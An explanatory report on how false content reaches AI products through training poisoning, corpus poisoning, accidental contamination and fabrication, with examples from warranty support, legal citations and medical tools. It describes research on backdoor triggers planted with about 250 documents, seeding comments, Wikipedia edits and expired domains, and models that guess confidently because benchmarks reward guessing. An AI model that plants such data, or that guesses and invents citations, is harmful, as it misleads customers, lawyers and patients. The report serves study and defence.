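# Poisoned data and wrong answers in customer support, legal research and medical AI

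## How false content reaches an AI product's answers

Chatbots, AI search summaries and the assistants on company help pages draw on the text used to train the underlying language model and on documents the product retrieves when a question comes in. False content in either, such as a scam phone number or a disease that does not exist, can turn up in an answer. *Poisoned data* is false content that someone has deliberately placed where an AI system will learn from it or retrieve it. *Accidental contamination* is false content that gets into the same places without anyone intending to mislead an AI system. A model can also make up a false statement without a false source, which is called *fabrication* or, more commonly, hallucination. The three are hard to tell apart from the answer alone, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

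### How a model learns, and what a product adds

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), based on the text so far. It writes a reply by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

The probabilities come mostly from *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, when developers run the model over text collected mainly from the web. The model predicts each next token, and the software compares the prediction with the actual token and slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the actual token more probable. This procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true, so it treats a parody of a warranty page the same way as a genuine one.

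Training a large language model takes so much text that developers scrape it from across the web. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, quotes an estimate of 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion parameters. One major source is Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages going back to 2008, which held more than 9.5 petabytes when the Mozilla Foundation examined it for *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024). Much of the web is *user-generated content*, meaning text that members of the public post on sites such as Reddit or Wikipedia. The AI company Anthropic points out that anyone with a blog may be writing something that ends up in a model's training data.

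After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Given a customer's question, it might well produce three more, because web pages often look like that. *Instruction tuning* turns the model into an assistant by training it further on example requests paired with good replies. Developers use far fewer examples than in pretraining and choose them more carefully. Usually, people then compare alternative replies, and developers train the model towards the kind that people prefer. These stages mostly shape the form of an answer, but the model also learns any facts in the examples.

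A company that wants a support assistant usually starts with an existing model and writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes every conversation. It may also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more on the company's own material, such as past support chats. It may then connect the model to company documents or to web search. Vassilev and colleagues illustrate this last step with a financial assistant that answers questions about a fictional firm, ACME. Software looks up documents about ACME's results and gives them to the model together with the system prompt and the conversation so far. The model receives the instructions and documents as one run of text. Attackers can exploit this by hiding commands in a document, which is called prompt injection, but a false sentence about ACME's income can mislead the model without any hidden command.

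### One warranty question, four sources of error

Suppose a customer asks a manufacturer's assistant, "Does my warranty cover water damage?" The policy excludes water damage, but the assistant replies, "Yes, your warranty covers water damage for 24 months from the date of purchase." This could have happened in at least four ways.

The pretraining text may have included a web page with the 24-month claim, such as a mistaken forum post or a fake review site. Training on that page slightly changed the model's parameters, and the claim is now part of the model. Taking the page down today would not remove the claim from the model, because that requires retraining or editing it. If the page's author put the claim there to mislead AI systems, this is *training poisoning*, in which poisoned data enters the text a model is trained on and changes the model itself.

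The error may instead have come from the fine-tuning data. The manufacturer may have trained its assistant on old support chats, including some in which an agent misread the policy or correctly described an earlier version. A saboteur could also add such records, which would again be training poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues note that data for instruction tuning and preference training may come from large numbers of human participants, so possible saboteurs include people outside the company.

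In the third case, the product searched for the answer, fetched a bad page and repeated it, though the model had learned nothing false about warranties. The page could be an out-of-date PDF on the company's own server or a scam site imitating the manufacturer's. If someone planted the page, this is *corpus poisoning*, in which the poisoned data is in the documents or web pages a product searches and the model itself is unchanged. Bad source selection is older than the current chatbots. In November 2020, Amazon opened an inquiry after its voice assistant Alexa gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers drawn from misleading online sources. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) distinguishes this incident from falsehoods a model picks up in training.

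The remaining possibility is that there is no false source. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The researchers also prove that errors like this should arise even when the training text is error-free.

The argument runs through a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and erroneous ones. Any language model can do this sorting: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold, and erroneous otherwise. Test the sorter on a half-and-half mix of true statements and random errors, and its mistakes put a floor under the false statements the model will generate:

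error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting mistake rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to possible errors, which is tiny when there are many ways to be wrong. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from real frequencies, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep it small. So a model that cannot tell true statements from false ones on some subject will produce false ones if it answers.

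A person's name doesn't indicate their birthday, so a model has no pattern to use in telling a correct birthday from a wrong one. For arbitrary facts like this, Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong.

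A small manufacturer's warranty period seems much like a birthday, because nothing about a product's name indicates whether the warranty lasts 12, 24 or 36 months. The formula is nearly useless for yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer, and the paper covers them with separate theorems. False statements in the training text also cause errors, which add to this floor.

The customer sees the same sentence in all four cases. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "source barrier" for the situation where a chatbot answers without fetching documents, so the user has no source to inspect and must trust the answer. A cited page helps, although the model may have misrepresented its contents.

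The manufacturer can do somewhat better by checking its logs. If the assistant fetched a document containing the 24-month claim, that document is the likely source. If it didn't, the model either learned the claim in training or made it up. Finding out which would mean searching the training text, whose details developers do not usually publish. The causes can also combine. For example, a fetched page might correctly mention a warranty but omit water damage, and the model might then make up the missing detail.

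### Why the wrong answer sounds confident

Warranty terms, help pages and encyclopaedia entries mostly use flat declarative sentences. A model trained on them writes in the same style whether its content comes from the official policy, a forum post or no source at all, so readers can't judge the quality of the source from the fluency of the answer. Rewriting can also remove signs that a source is bad. Someone who lands on a scam page may notice the odd web address or clumsy layout, but neither appears in a two-line answer drawn from that page.

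*AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports an example from shopping advice. In tests by the company Podqi, 57% of the chatbot answers that showed a risky site recommended it as a place to shop, and only 9% warned the shopper away.

Training also makes models more likely to guess. Developers tune models to do well on standard tests, and most of those tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability *p* of being right then has a positive expected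 score only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, a wrong answer loses nine points.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), in its review of explanations for hallucination, lists training on human ratings as another possible source, because raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them. It also cites a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination across all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable, because a system that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Much of this disagreement seems to be about whether "I don't know" counts as an error.

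Guessing is still common in the newest models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. These figures measure how readily a model guesses when it does not know the answer to a factual question, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. Astra ranked second among all models for accuracy on the same test.

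Models do have some internal signs of uncertainty. Larger models can estimate reasonably well whether their answers to multiple-choice questions are right. After pretraining, GPT-4's internal probabilities closely matched its actual accuracy, though the match was weaker after later training. But the wording of a reply may not reflect these probabilities. Such signals would presumably help more against fabrication than against poisoned data, since a model assigns a high probability to a falsehood it has learned thoroughly.

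### Planted or accidental, with a trigger or without

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is an example of accidental contamination. It sounds like a laboratory technique but means nothing. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, software engineer Alexander Magazinov suspected that it came from the faulty digitising of a two-column article from 1959, where "vegetative" appeared in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right.

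Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* reports that researchers at Queensland University of Technology found the phrase in the output of GPT-3 but not of older models, and concluded that it had probably entered through Common Crawl. Nobody involved was trying to fool a model, and *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, by three of the researchers (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025), calls the phrase a "digital fossil", an error that AI systems preserve and reinforce.

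The Reddit group r/poison had 46,000 followers by August 2026. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes coordinated groups posting falsehoods as first-person stories, the sort of user-generated content that AI developers prize. DuckDuckGo's AI search summary once repeated the claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Search summaries are normally generated from pages fetched for the query, so this was more likely corpus poisoning, but the same posts could later enter a model's training data.

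| Where the false statement sits | If someone planted it for an AI | If nobody meant to mislead an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Web page in the pretraining text | Training poisoning | Accidental contamination |
| Record in the fine-tuning data | Training poisoning | Accidental contamination |
| Document or page fetched for the question | Corpus poisoning | Accidental contamination |
| Nowhere | Does not arise | Fabrication |

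The difference between the two columns is intent, which is often impossible to know. A fraudster who posts a fake support number to catch people searching the web contaminates AI training or search data by accident. If the fraudster wrote the same page with chatbots in mind, it would be poisoned data, though the harm to a customer who calls the number would be the same.

Some planted content affects a model's behaviour only when a *trigger*, a particular word or phrase, activates it. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute used as few as 250 poisoned documents to make models write gibberish after the word "SUDO" in angle brackets and behave normally otherwise. Vassilev and colleagues describe a variant in which a trigger word makes a model summarise text incorrectly.

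Most planted false facts need no trigger, such as a secret phrase in the question. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and then asked ordinary questions about capitals, without a trigger. Likewise, an everyday customer question is enough to produce the warranty error. Most experiments on data poisoning have used triggers, so applying their results to false facts takes some care.

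### Retrieval grounding and citation checking

In *retrieval grounding*, also called retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, the product turns the customer's question into a search, ranks the matching documents, adds the best ones to the prompt and tells the model to base its reply on them. For the warranty question, the prompt would ideally include the current policy document. The material can come from the open web, a company's own files or a structured source such as a *knowledge graph*, a database that stores facts as linked pairs, like a drug and the disease it treats.

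*Citation checking* means testing whether a cited source exists, whether it contains the words quoted from it, and whether it supports the claim. Models can fail each of these tests separately. Sadeddine and colleagues note that models may invent a source, as has happened with court cases, or make up an answer and attribute it to a real source. If the assistant cites "Warranty Terms, section 4", a checker first looks for the document and the section, then for any quoted wording, and finally reads the passage to see whether it covers water damage to this product for 24 months. The checker can be a person or software, including a second language model.

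## Three views of the risk

A wrong warranty answer can come from training data, from a fetched page or from no source, and people who study such errors disagree about which cause matters most. Some researchers consider training poisoning a serious danger. Others think most of the wrong answers people get are fabricated or come from pages fetched when the question is asked, which would make training poisoning a minor cause. Developers of legal and medical tools tend to argue that a well-designed product can stop a false answer whatever the model has learned. These positions overlap. One medical team at New York University, for example, argues both that models are easy to poison and that automatic checks can catch the results.

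### Training poisoning as a danger of its own

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) argues that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents however large the training set is. In its experiments, 250 documents were enough to poison the largest model, which had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. The same number worked on a model about a twentieth of the size. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models safer because their training sets are bigger. Controlling 0.1% of the largest model's data, a share that earlier researchers had used, would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiments. If this result holds generally, the attacker's job gets no harder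 as training sets grow.

The attacker still has to get those documents into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, describe how an attacker could do this through the comment sections of ordinary websites. An attacker who automatically posts comments under enough articles doesn't need access to the developer's systems or even to know which pages the developer will collect. Most of the comments would never reach a model, but Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker could get 250 poisoned documents into the training set by posting on between 100,000 and a million pages, which is feasible with automated tools.

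Standard tests may then miss the damage. A model with a *backdoor*, meaning a planted behaviour that only a trigger activates, looks normal unless a tester types the trigger. Ordinary misinformation can also go undetected. Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon at NYU Langone, and his team simulated an attack on medical topics in the Pile, a popular training dataset. The poisoning significantly raised the risk of medical harm, but the most popular open-source benchmarks did not detect it. A hospital could therefore choose a poisoned model because it scored well on these tests.

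Repairing a poisoned model is also hard, since it may mean retraining from scratch. Graf and colleagues are especially concerned about models for less widely used languages, where an attacker can more easily flood the available text with poisoned data. They are also especially concerned about developers who publish their data sources and filters, because an attacker can use that information to test an attack in advance.

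These researchers acknowledge limits to their case. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the 250-document result extends to larger models or to more harmful behaviour. It notes that earlier work found it harder to make a model write insecure code or drop its safety rules than to make it produce gibberish. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any page into the training data, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make it longer. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Graf and colleagues tested a single, openly published data pipeline, posted nothing on live websites, and saw much of the effect disappear after instruction tuning, especially in their larger models.

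Another difference is that the 250 documents taught models to respond to a nonsense trigger, which little else in the training text would contradict, while every correct statement of a drug's dose would contradict a false one. The NYU team's result also concerns a share of the data, 0.001%, and not a fixed number of documents. In a training set of 11 trillion tokens, that share would be 110 million tokens, about 260 times as much text as Souly and colleagues planted. So it's plausible that very little text can plant a backdoor while a false medical claim takes much more.

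### Fabrication and live pages as the main causes

Models can fabricate answers without an attacker, and Kalai and colleagues showed that they can do so even without false training text. They don't compare fabrication with poisoning, but their argument implies that models will keep making errors on any subject where facts are sparse, whereas a planted falsehood affects only the questions that involve it.

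Invented court cases are probably the clearest example. National Magazine's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (2026) explains that most public chatbots cannot search legal databases, so they predict what a citation should look like. Someone guessing the leading Ontario case on spousal support might try *Smith v. Smith, 2018 ONSC 1234*, because Smith is a common surname and ONSC, the Ontario Superior Court, issues more decisions than any other court. A chatbot guesses in much the same way but does not warn the user that it is guessing. This explanation requires no poisoned data, and it is hard to see what anyone would gain by planting hundreds of different fake cases.

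*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports no consistent fall in invented citations across eight generations of ChatGPT models. Fake cases now appear in court filings, and possibly in a Quebec judgment. If that text enters later training sets, the invented citations could accidentally contaminate the data and reappear in model output.

Security specialists worry about deliberate falsehoods, but several expect attackers to plant them in the sources that AI products search rather than in training data. Stoner argues in *Or How I Learned To Poison The LLM Supply Chain* that poisoned training data takes months or years to have an effect and must survive filters and later training, while a page in the search results can work immediately. He got chatbots to name him world champion of a card game using a $12 website and one Wikipedia edit that cited it. An attacker can also test the chatbot the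 next day and adjust the page if the trick didn't work.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) make a similar case in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* about deep-research agents, AI systems that run many searches and write a report with citations. Although these agents consult many sources, on many topics they keep returning to the same few Reddit, Wikipedia or forum pages, which anyone can add to. An attacker who finds one of those pages can poison it without knowing the user's exact question or which model will answer it.

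In medicine, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* also rates prompt injection, which happens while a tool is in use, as often more pressing than data poisoning, at least for tools that retrieve documents or act as agents. This comparison doesn't cover false statements about drugs, so it supports the case for monitoring live sources but doesn't show that they cause most medical errors.

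The sharpest dispute over whether wrong answers come from training or search concerns Russian propaganda. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots had repeated claims from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network in 33% of answers to relevant questions. It suggested that the network was "grooming" the models by publishing falsehoods to get into their training data or search results. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports 5% from its own small audit, and criticises NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for not separating claims that chatbots repeated from claims they flagged as false. It attributes the remaining errors mainly to *data voids*, topics that reliable sources barely cover, so a search returns whatever is available. Links to Pravda sites appeared almost only in answers to narrow questions that matched Pravda stories. If the models had absorbed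 the propaganda in training, the researchers argue, it should have appeared in answers to a wider range of questions.

This seems a reasonable but inconclusive argument against training poisoning, and the researchers call their audit preliminary. It is a much weaker argument against planted pages. A propagandist who writes about a topic nobody else covers is deliberately exploiting a data void, and when a chatbot fetches the page, that is corpus poisoning. The researchers acknowledge that people may create data voids artificially.

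Live pages can also become training data. Stoner's Wikipedia edit survived from early 2025 until he published his account in 2026, and he expects models trained on copies of Wikipedia from that period to have absorbed it. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026), the columnist Anika Collier Navaroli warns that such material loses its citations and sources once it becomes training data, so journalists can no longer check it. Her claim that AI companies forever keep whatever their chatbots ingest seems too strong, since the filters that Graf and colleagues tested removed most pages with comments. But a falsehood that a search tool repeats as fact could well end up in a model within a year.

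The claim that training poisoning is a minor cause is therefore based mostly on attackers' incentives and on the fact that models fabricate even without poisoning, rather than on a count of real errors by cause.

### Containing the problem through product design

A company that builds on someone else's model usually can't inspect the training data and can't afford to retrain the model whenever it finds an error. But it can decide which documents the model reads and which answers reach the customer. If the documents are trustworthy and software checks each answer, what the model learned in training should matter much less.

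Legal publishers are well placed to try this because they own large collections of real cases. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) notes that companies have marketed some research tools with retrieval grounding as hallucination-free. The best argument for such tools is that outsiders cannot easily add to the collection. Zhang and colleagues are concerned about the open web, but they agree that assuming an attacker can write to a proprietary or curated store is often unrealistic. A publisher can also look up every case an answer cites before showing it to a lawyer.

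In medicine, Oermann's team has built a checker that compares a model's statements with a knowledge graph. In a simulation, it flagged 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models. Because it examines the output, it works with any model and can flag a false claim about a drug whether someone planted it or the model made it up. According to NYU Langone, it runs on consumer-grade hardware. If, as the team argues, benchmarks can't identify a poisoned model before a hospital adopts it, the hospital has good reason to check the answers one by one.

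*CuraView* (2026) presents another medical checking system and argues that high benchmark scores do not translate directly into clinical reliability. It criticizes well-known medical models for offering no way to check their output against an individual patient's record. Such a check matters because a statement about a drug can be true in general but wrong for a particular patient, and a graph of general medical facts would not reveal the error. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends combining several safeguards, including tests with deliberate misinformation, comparison with biomedical knowledge bases, and checks on where retrieved content came from.

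The evidence so far is less reassuring than the marketing. *Commit or Abstain?* cites an evaluation in which commercial legal tools with retrieval grounding hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. In a separate study the rate for general-purpose models was 58% or more, so grounding probably helps a lot, but a lawyer can't rely on a tool that is wrong once in every three to six queries. *Who Checks the Citations?* calls for a shift of attention to verification, but the best system in its own results scored only 68.8% on F1, a measure that combines the share of errors a checker catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Misrepresented content, the kind of error most likely to distort the outcome of a case, was the hardest to detect.

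Zhang and colleagues found that excluding user-generated web content blocked their attack but made the reports worse, and that simple detection software didn't reliably spot the planted text. Containment therefore looks most promising for a closed library with clear facts to check against, such as case law or drug interactions. It looks much harder for a shopping assistant, whose users may want the kind of personal recommendations people post on Reddit.

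### The questions that divide them

Almost everyone here distrusts the standard tests, if for different reasons. They disagree about where to spend money. Graf and colleagues want developers to handle comments separately from the main text of a page and to flag pages where anyone can post. Kalai and colleagues would change how tests score a guess. The data-void researchers would support journalism on neglected topics and put warnings on searches that return little reliable material. Oermann's team would check every answer. Which of these is the better investment depends largely on four questions:

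1. **Does planted text reach training data?** Souly and colleagues gave their attacker control of a fixed number of training documents. Outside the laboratory, a planted page has to survive collection, text extraction and filtering, and the largest AI companies may do these differently from the open pipeline that Graf and colleagues studied.

2. **If it does, does it change the answers people get?** Gibberish after a secret word is easy to measure. It is less clear how often a planted false fact survives instruction tuning and turns up in reply to an ordinary question, or whether it then affects what someone decides.

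3. **Which route explains the failures in each sector?** The answer may well differ between them. Invented court cases look like fabrication, and fake support numbers look like the work of fetched pages. Medical errors are harder to assign, since a false claim about a treatment could come from training data, from a web page or from the model's own guess.

4. **Do grounding and checking repair the errors?** Retrieval can supply a fact that the model never learned, but it can also bring in a planted page. Citation checking can expose an invented case. It would have done nothing about Stoner's championship, because the cited website existed and supported the claim.

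## Whether planted text reaches training data

Early research on data poisoning mostly assumed that the poisoned data was already in the training set and studied its effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker could get it there. It identifies two weak points that exist because a web page can change after someone has chosen it for a dataset.

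Several large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer has to download the images from those addresses. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, which anyone can buy. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets for $60. They bought a few expired domains, served no images from them, and over six months counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have tampered with.

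Wikipedia was the other weak point. Developers train on periodic copies of the site, so a copy can preserve a false edit that volunteers soon remove. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have planted edits in 6.5% of English Wikipedia's documents, and 22 of the 35 other language editions they analysed looked even easier to poison. They expect the real figure to be lower, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals. They also checked two image datasets for signs that somebody had already bought domains to poison the data. They found one suspicious domain, which its new owner was using to show advertisements.

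These methods depend on knowing in advance which sources developers will use, and sources this predictable are a small part of a modern training set. Wikipedia accounts for 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the openly published collection that Graf and colleagues studied, while Common Crawl accounts for 97%. An attacker who wants to use the rest of the web has to put text on many pages and hope that developers select some of them.

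### How much text is enough

The usual estimate of how many planted pages must survive into the training data is 250, from an October 2025 study by Souly and colleagues. The team, from Anthropic and two British institutes, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. They trained some of the smaller models on half or double the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of clean data from the effect of model size.

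The researchers tested the gibberish trigger by giving each model 300 prompts with and without it and comparing the *perplexity* of the replies, which measures how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly broken. With 250 planted documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough to make the trigger work in any model. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

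The success of a trigger that switched a model from English to German also depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. In fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the same behavior from 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

None of this shows that 250 documents could plant a false warranty period. Souly and colleagues distinguish attacks that make a model's output collapse, which they call the trivial case, from attacks that change what a model asserts, and they didn't test the second kind. They also say they haven't demonstrated a complete attack, because they didn't test whether the gibberish trigger survives realistic later training. In a small experiment on the German trigger, extra training on German questions with English answers cut the trigger's success rate to nearly zero in one model and below 30%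 in another. But that training targeted the planted behaviour, and a developer wouldn't normally know what to target.

It is also uncertain whether the number stays constant for much larger training sets. English FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web text, has more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). That is nearly 60 times the largest training set in the 250-document study. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poisoned data varies with its size and how far training has progressed. That paper measures damage to a model's predictions on clean text, not the response to a trigger, so its results don't directly conflict with those of the 250-document study.

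### Following a comment into the training set

Graf and colleagues' July 2026 analysis, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that text planted on a web page ends up in a finished training set. It breaks the journey into three stages and multiplies the probabilities:

P(included) = P(page accepts the text) × P(text survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

For the first stage, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl release for signs of a comment section and found them on 3.4% of the pages.

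The second stage is text extraction. A crawler saves a page's code, and software then strips out menus and keeps what looks like the main text. Graf and colleagues replaced the real comments in saved pages with their own short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the extraction tool used for Dolma 3. The planted text survived in 71.9% of cases.

Filtering removes far more. Simple rules on things like length, repetition and blocked addresses let through 28.8% of the remaining pages. A check for English passed 40.4% of those, and an automatic quality score passed 47.1% of what was left. Overall, 5.5% of the pages that entered filtering passed all three steps.

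The overall estimate is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. Getting 250 poisoned pages into the training set would take 250 ÷ 0.0013, which is roughly 190,000 pages:

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left out of 190,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | about 6,500 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | about 4,600 |
| Page survives filtering | 5.5% | about 250 |

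The 190,000 includes all the pages that have no comment section, so an attacker would post only about 6,500 comments. That seems well within reach of an ordinary spam operation.

The true number of pages is probably higher. The 3.4% counts any page with a comment section, even if commenting requires an account. In a broader count, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, accepted them from people without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, the overall chance would fall to about 0.03%, and the number of pages would rise from 190,000 to more than 800,000. Some sites also have defences against bots that don't show up in a saved page, and the researchers posted only to their own test sites. HALFLIFE also starts from pages that Common Crawl has already collected, whereas a real comment would have to be posted before the crawler visited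 and still be there when it did.

However, an attacker could plant text gradually. English FineWeb draws on Common Crawl releases from 2013 to 2025, so comments posted over several years could add up.

A bigger problem with combining the two studies is that their texts differ in length and form. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens and contained long stretches of gibberish. The comments in HALFLIFE were a few dozen words of fluent English on pages about unrelated topics. At roughly 50 tokens each, 250 of them would contain about 12,500 tokens, or 3% of the text Souly and colleagues planted. Neither study tested whether so little text, in that form, would have any effect. HALFLIFE makes a good case that a determined spammer could get text into an open training set, but a much weaker one that 250 comments would be enough to affect a model.

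### Why advertisements don't get through

Graf and colleagues ran the same analysis on automatically placed advertisements, which let anyone pay to put words on other people's websites, and found that essentially none of the text reaches a training set.

The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages. About 93% were empty placeholders, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl doesn't run them. No slot contained a text advertisement. The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most slots filled, but three-quarters of them held a separate embedded page whose text the crawler couldn't read. Only 5.6% had readable text, which consisted of Google's own topic suggestions and stray bits of code, with nothing written by advertisers.

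This protection against poisoning is a side effect of the way advertising networks keep their material separate from the host page. The evidence for it covers only automatically placed advertisements, because Graf and colleagues left out sponsored articles and affiliate links, which a site's owner chooses or approves.

### What models learned from planted comments

Graf and colleagues trained their own models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, to see whether such comments would change them. They took three pairs of rivals from an earlier study, *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024): Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short exchanges favouring the first name for reasons such as comfort, safety or cost. They mixed 40 into the training text and kept 20 for testing. They tested whether the model gave a higher probability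 to a sentence favouring Citroën than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

A model with no leaning would score 50%, and the clean models scored between 52% and 55%. When planted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, scores rose to between 71% and 74%. At 0.001%, the largest model's score rose from 52.5% to 63.7%. The experiment used no trigger, so it is closer to the case of a wrong product answer than the gibberish experiment is.

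The researchers then instruction-tuned the models on ordinary chat and safety examples that contained none of the planted text. The table shows how far the models shifted towards the planted preference, in percentage points, at the 0.1% rate. The last column is for comments written as plain prose, without the labels that mark a question and an answer.

| Model size (parameters) | Before tuning | After tuning | After tuning, plain prose |
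|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | +9.0 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | +7.7 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | +2.0 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | −0.3 |

The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. With only 20 test questions per pair, a shift of two or three points could easily be chance. The plain-prose comments, which look most like something a real person would post, left essentially no effect in the two largest models. All of these models are tiny by current standards. If the trend continues, this sort of comment would hardly affect a commercial assistant, but nobody has run the experiment at that scale.

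The results before tuning hint that Souly and colleagues' rule extends beyond triggers, and that the absolute amount of planted text may matter most for preferences too. Graf and colleagues set the amount of planted text as a share of the training data, but each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the shares can be converted to token counts. The 65-million-parameter model at the 0.01% rate received about 260,000 planted tokens, and its score rose by 9.5 points. The 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% received about 284,000, and its score rose by 11.1 points, although it had trained on 11 times as much text overall. This is only a hint, since the experiment wasn't designed to test the rule and other pairs of models match less well.

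Even if the rule holds, an attack would need far more than 250 comments. About 260,000 tokens is more than 5,000 comments of the length used in HALFLIFE. At a 0.13% success rate, getting that many into training data would take about four million pages, to shift a model by ten points before any instruction tuning.

A preference between two carmakers is also easy to shift, because the clean models barely favored either one. The NYU medical experiment is a closer test of false facts, but it too put the text directly into the training data.

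### Propaganda in real training sets

HALFLIFE is a forecast. Other researchers have looked for propaganda in the collections that developers actually use.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, searched Common Crawl for English-language articles from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network. Common Crawl had 37 in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. That is 160 times as many as 250, but these are ordinary articles on many subjects, and a single Common Crawl release has around two billion pages.

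DFRLab tested whether archived text ends up in a model by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model without instruction tuning, the opening sentence of an article and checking how it continued. The model reproduced the rest of a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed US biolabs in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. In the same kind of test, the model reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had nearly 10,000 of its pages. Most Pravda articles are too recent to test this way because the model's training data ends in December 2023.

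The RT result is strong evidence that the article, or copies of it, got into the training data. The Doppelgänger result is harder to interpret. DFRLab takes it to show that archived pages aren't necessarily used for training. That is true, but a model can also learn from a page without being able to recite it. Neither result shows that anyone wrote the text for an AI system. RT presumably wrote for human readers, in which case its article is accidental contamination.

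Whether planted text reaches training data also depends largely on luck. The sites of Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, use scripts to load their articles, so Common Crawl archived empty pages. Press releases on the same sites were in plain code, and Llama could recite one of them nearly in full. It could also supply a company's phone number and web address when given the company's name from one such release. This may be the most worrying detail in the audit for customer support, since it means a contact number from an obscure press release can end up in a large model.

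The largest amounts of planted text come from governments that publish openly. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, compared Chinese state-coordinated news with the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training set. They found long runs of matching words in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share reached 24% among documents that mention political leaders and institutions. Commercial models could also complete between 3% and 10% of distinctive phrases from this material, so they were probably trained on it too. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* extracted 118 million state media articles from the FineWeb collections, which had already been filtered and deduplicated.

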